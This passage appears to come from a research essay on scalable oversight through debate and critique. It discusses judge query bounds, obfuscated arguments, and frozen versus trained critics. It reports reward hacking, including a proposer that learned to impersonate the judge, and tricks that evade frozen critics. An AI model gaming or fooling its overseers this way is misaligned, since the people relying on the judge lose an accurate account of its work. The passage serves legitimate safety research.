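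For a circuit with about a million gates ($2^{20}$), the judge reads at most 23 bits. In general, the judge can't manage with many fewer. Even if each choice of what to read next depends on earlier results, a judge making $\ell$ yes-or-no readings can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different places across all possible results. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, $\ell$ has to be at least about $\log_2 n$, or 20 for a million bits.

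Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the logarithmic bound to PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can decide in theory, by having Alice also write out the judge's own reasoning so that Bob can point to a faulty step in it. They say a million-bit question takes about 20 readings, however complex the problem, but the formula gives 43 if the circuit has $n^2$ gates.

The bound counts only the bits the judge reads. In the example with a million gates, Alice writes a million bits so that the judge needs to read only 23, and Bob has to find the faulty gate. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit for the judge but doubles the amount Alice writes. The theory also assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it ignores the computation needed to work out the arguments. Real debaters may be unable to write every step or find the error, as with obfuscated arguments.

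The bits are also easier to judge than prose. Anyone can check a logic gate by looking at three bits, but a person may need several pages of context to understand one disputed sentence of a legal argument. The bound is therefore a good reason to design debates that end in a small dispute, though it poorly estimates how many hours the judges will need.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

Arcadia Alignment's result suggests that developers could use an ordinary prompted critic and save the cost of training one. But Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did not help, and they say it is essential to train the critic alongside the proposer.

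The difference between selection and training could explain much of this. If a trick appears in one out of 10,000 solutions, a pool of 50 will contain it about 0.5% of the time, so best-of-N will rarely find it. Training can make a rare trick common and spread it to other problems, as happened when DeepMind's proposer learned to impersonate the judge. A frozen critic that misses the trick will keep missing it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work across many questions.

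Its ordinary critic also had an advantage that a critic in a training run usually lacks, because each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques. That averaging accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques.

DeepMind's frozen critics may not have been good enough. The policy started out slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so an untrained critic of similar ability might have been no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. In that case, Elasky and colleagues' results would predict no benefit. This remains a guess, because Kenton and colleagues used critics available through an API and don't say which models they were.

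The training set-up may have mattered too. With a frozen critic, the whole batch can train solutions, and there is less need to lower the learning rate for stability. Both would speed up hacking as well as learning, so a trained critic could look better partly because the proposer learns more slowly. The frozen-critic runs were preliminary, so the word "essential" seems too strong for them.

Training the critic risks producing false objections, as the MATH experiment showed. The results so far favor a prompted critic for choosing among finished solutions, where it takes little compute and seems to work. For long training runs, DeepMind's evidence still favors a trained critic, although nobody has compared the two using equal compute.

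A trainer could make this comparison fairly simply by drawing eight critiques from a frozen critic and collecting one verdict on each, instead of collecting eight verdicts on one critique. Eight solutions would then take 136 calls, fewer than the 153 needed when the critic is also trained. If the trained critic still kept the judge reliable for longer, averaging would no longer plausibly explain the disagreement.
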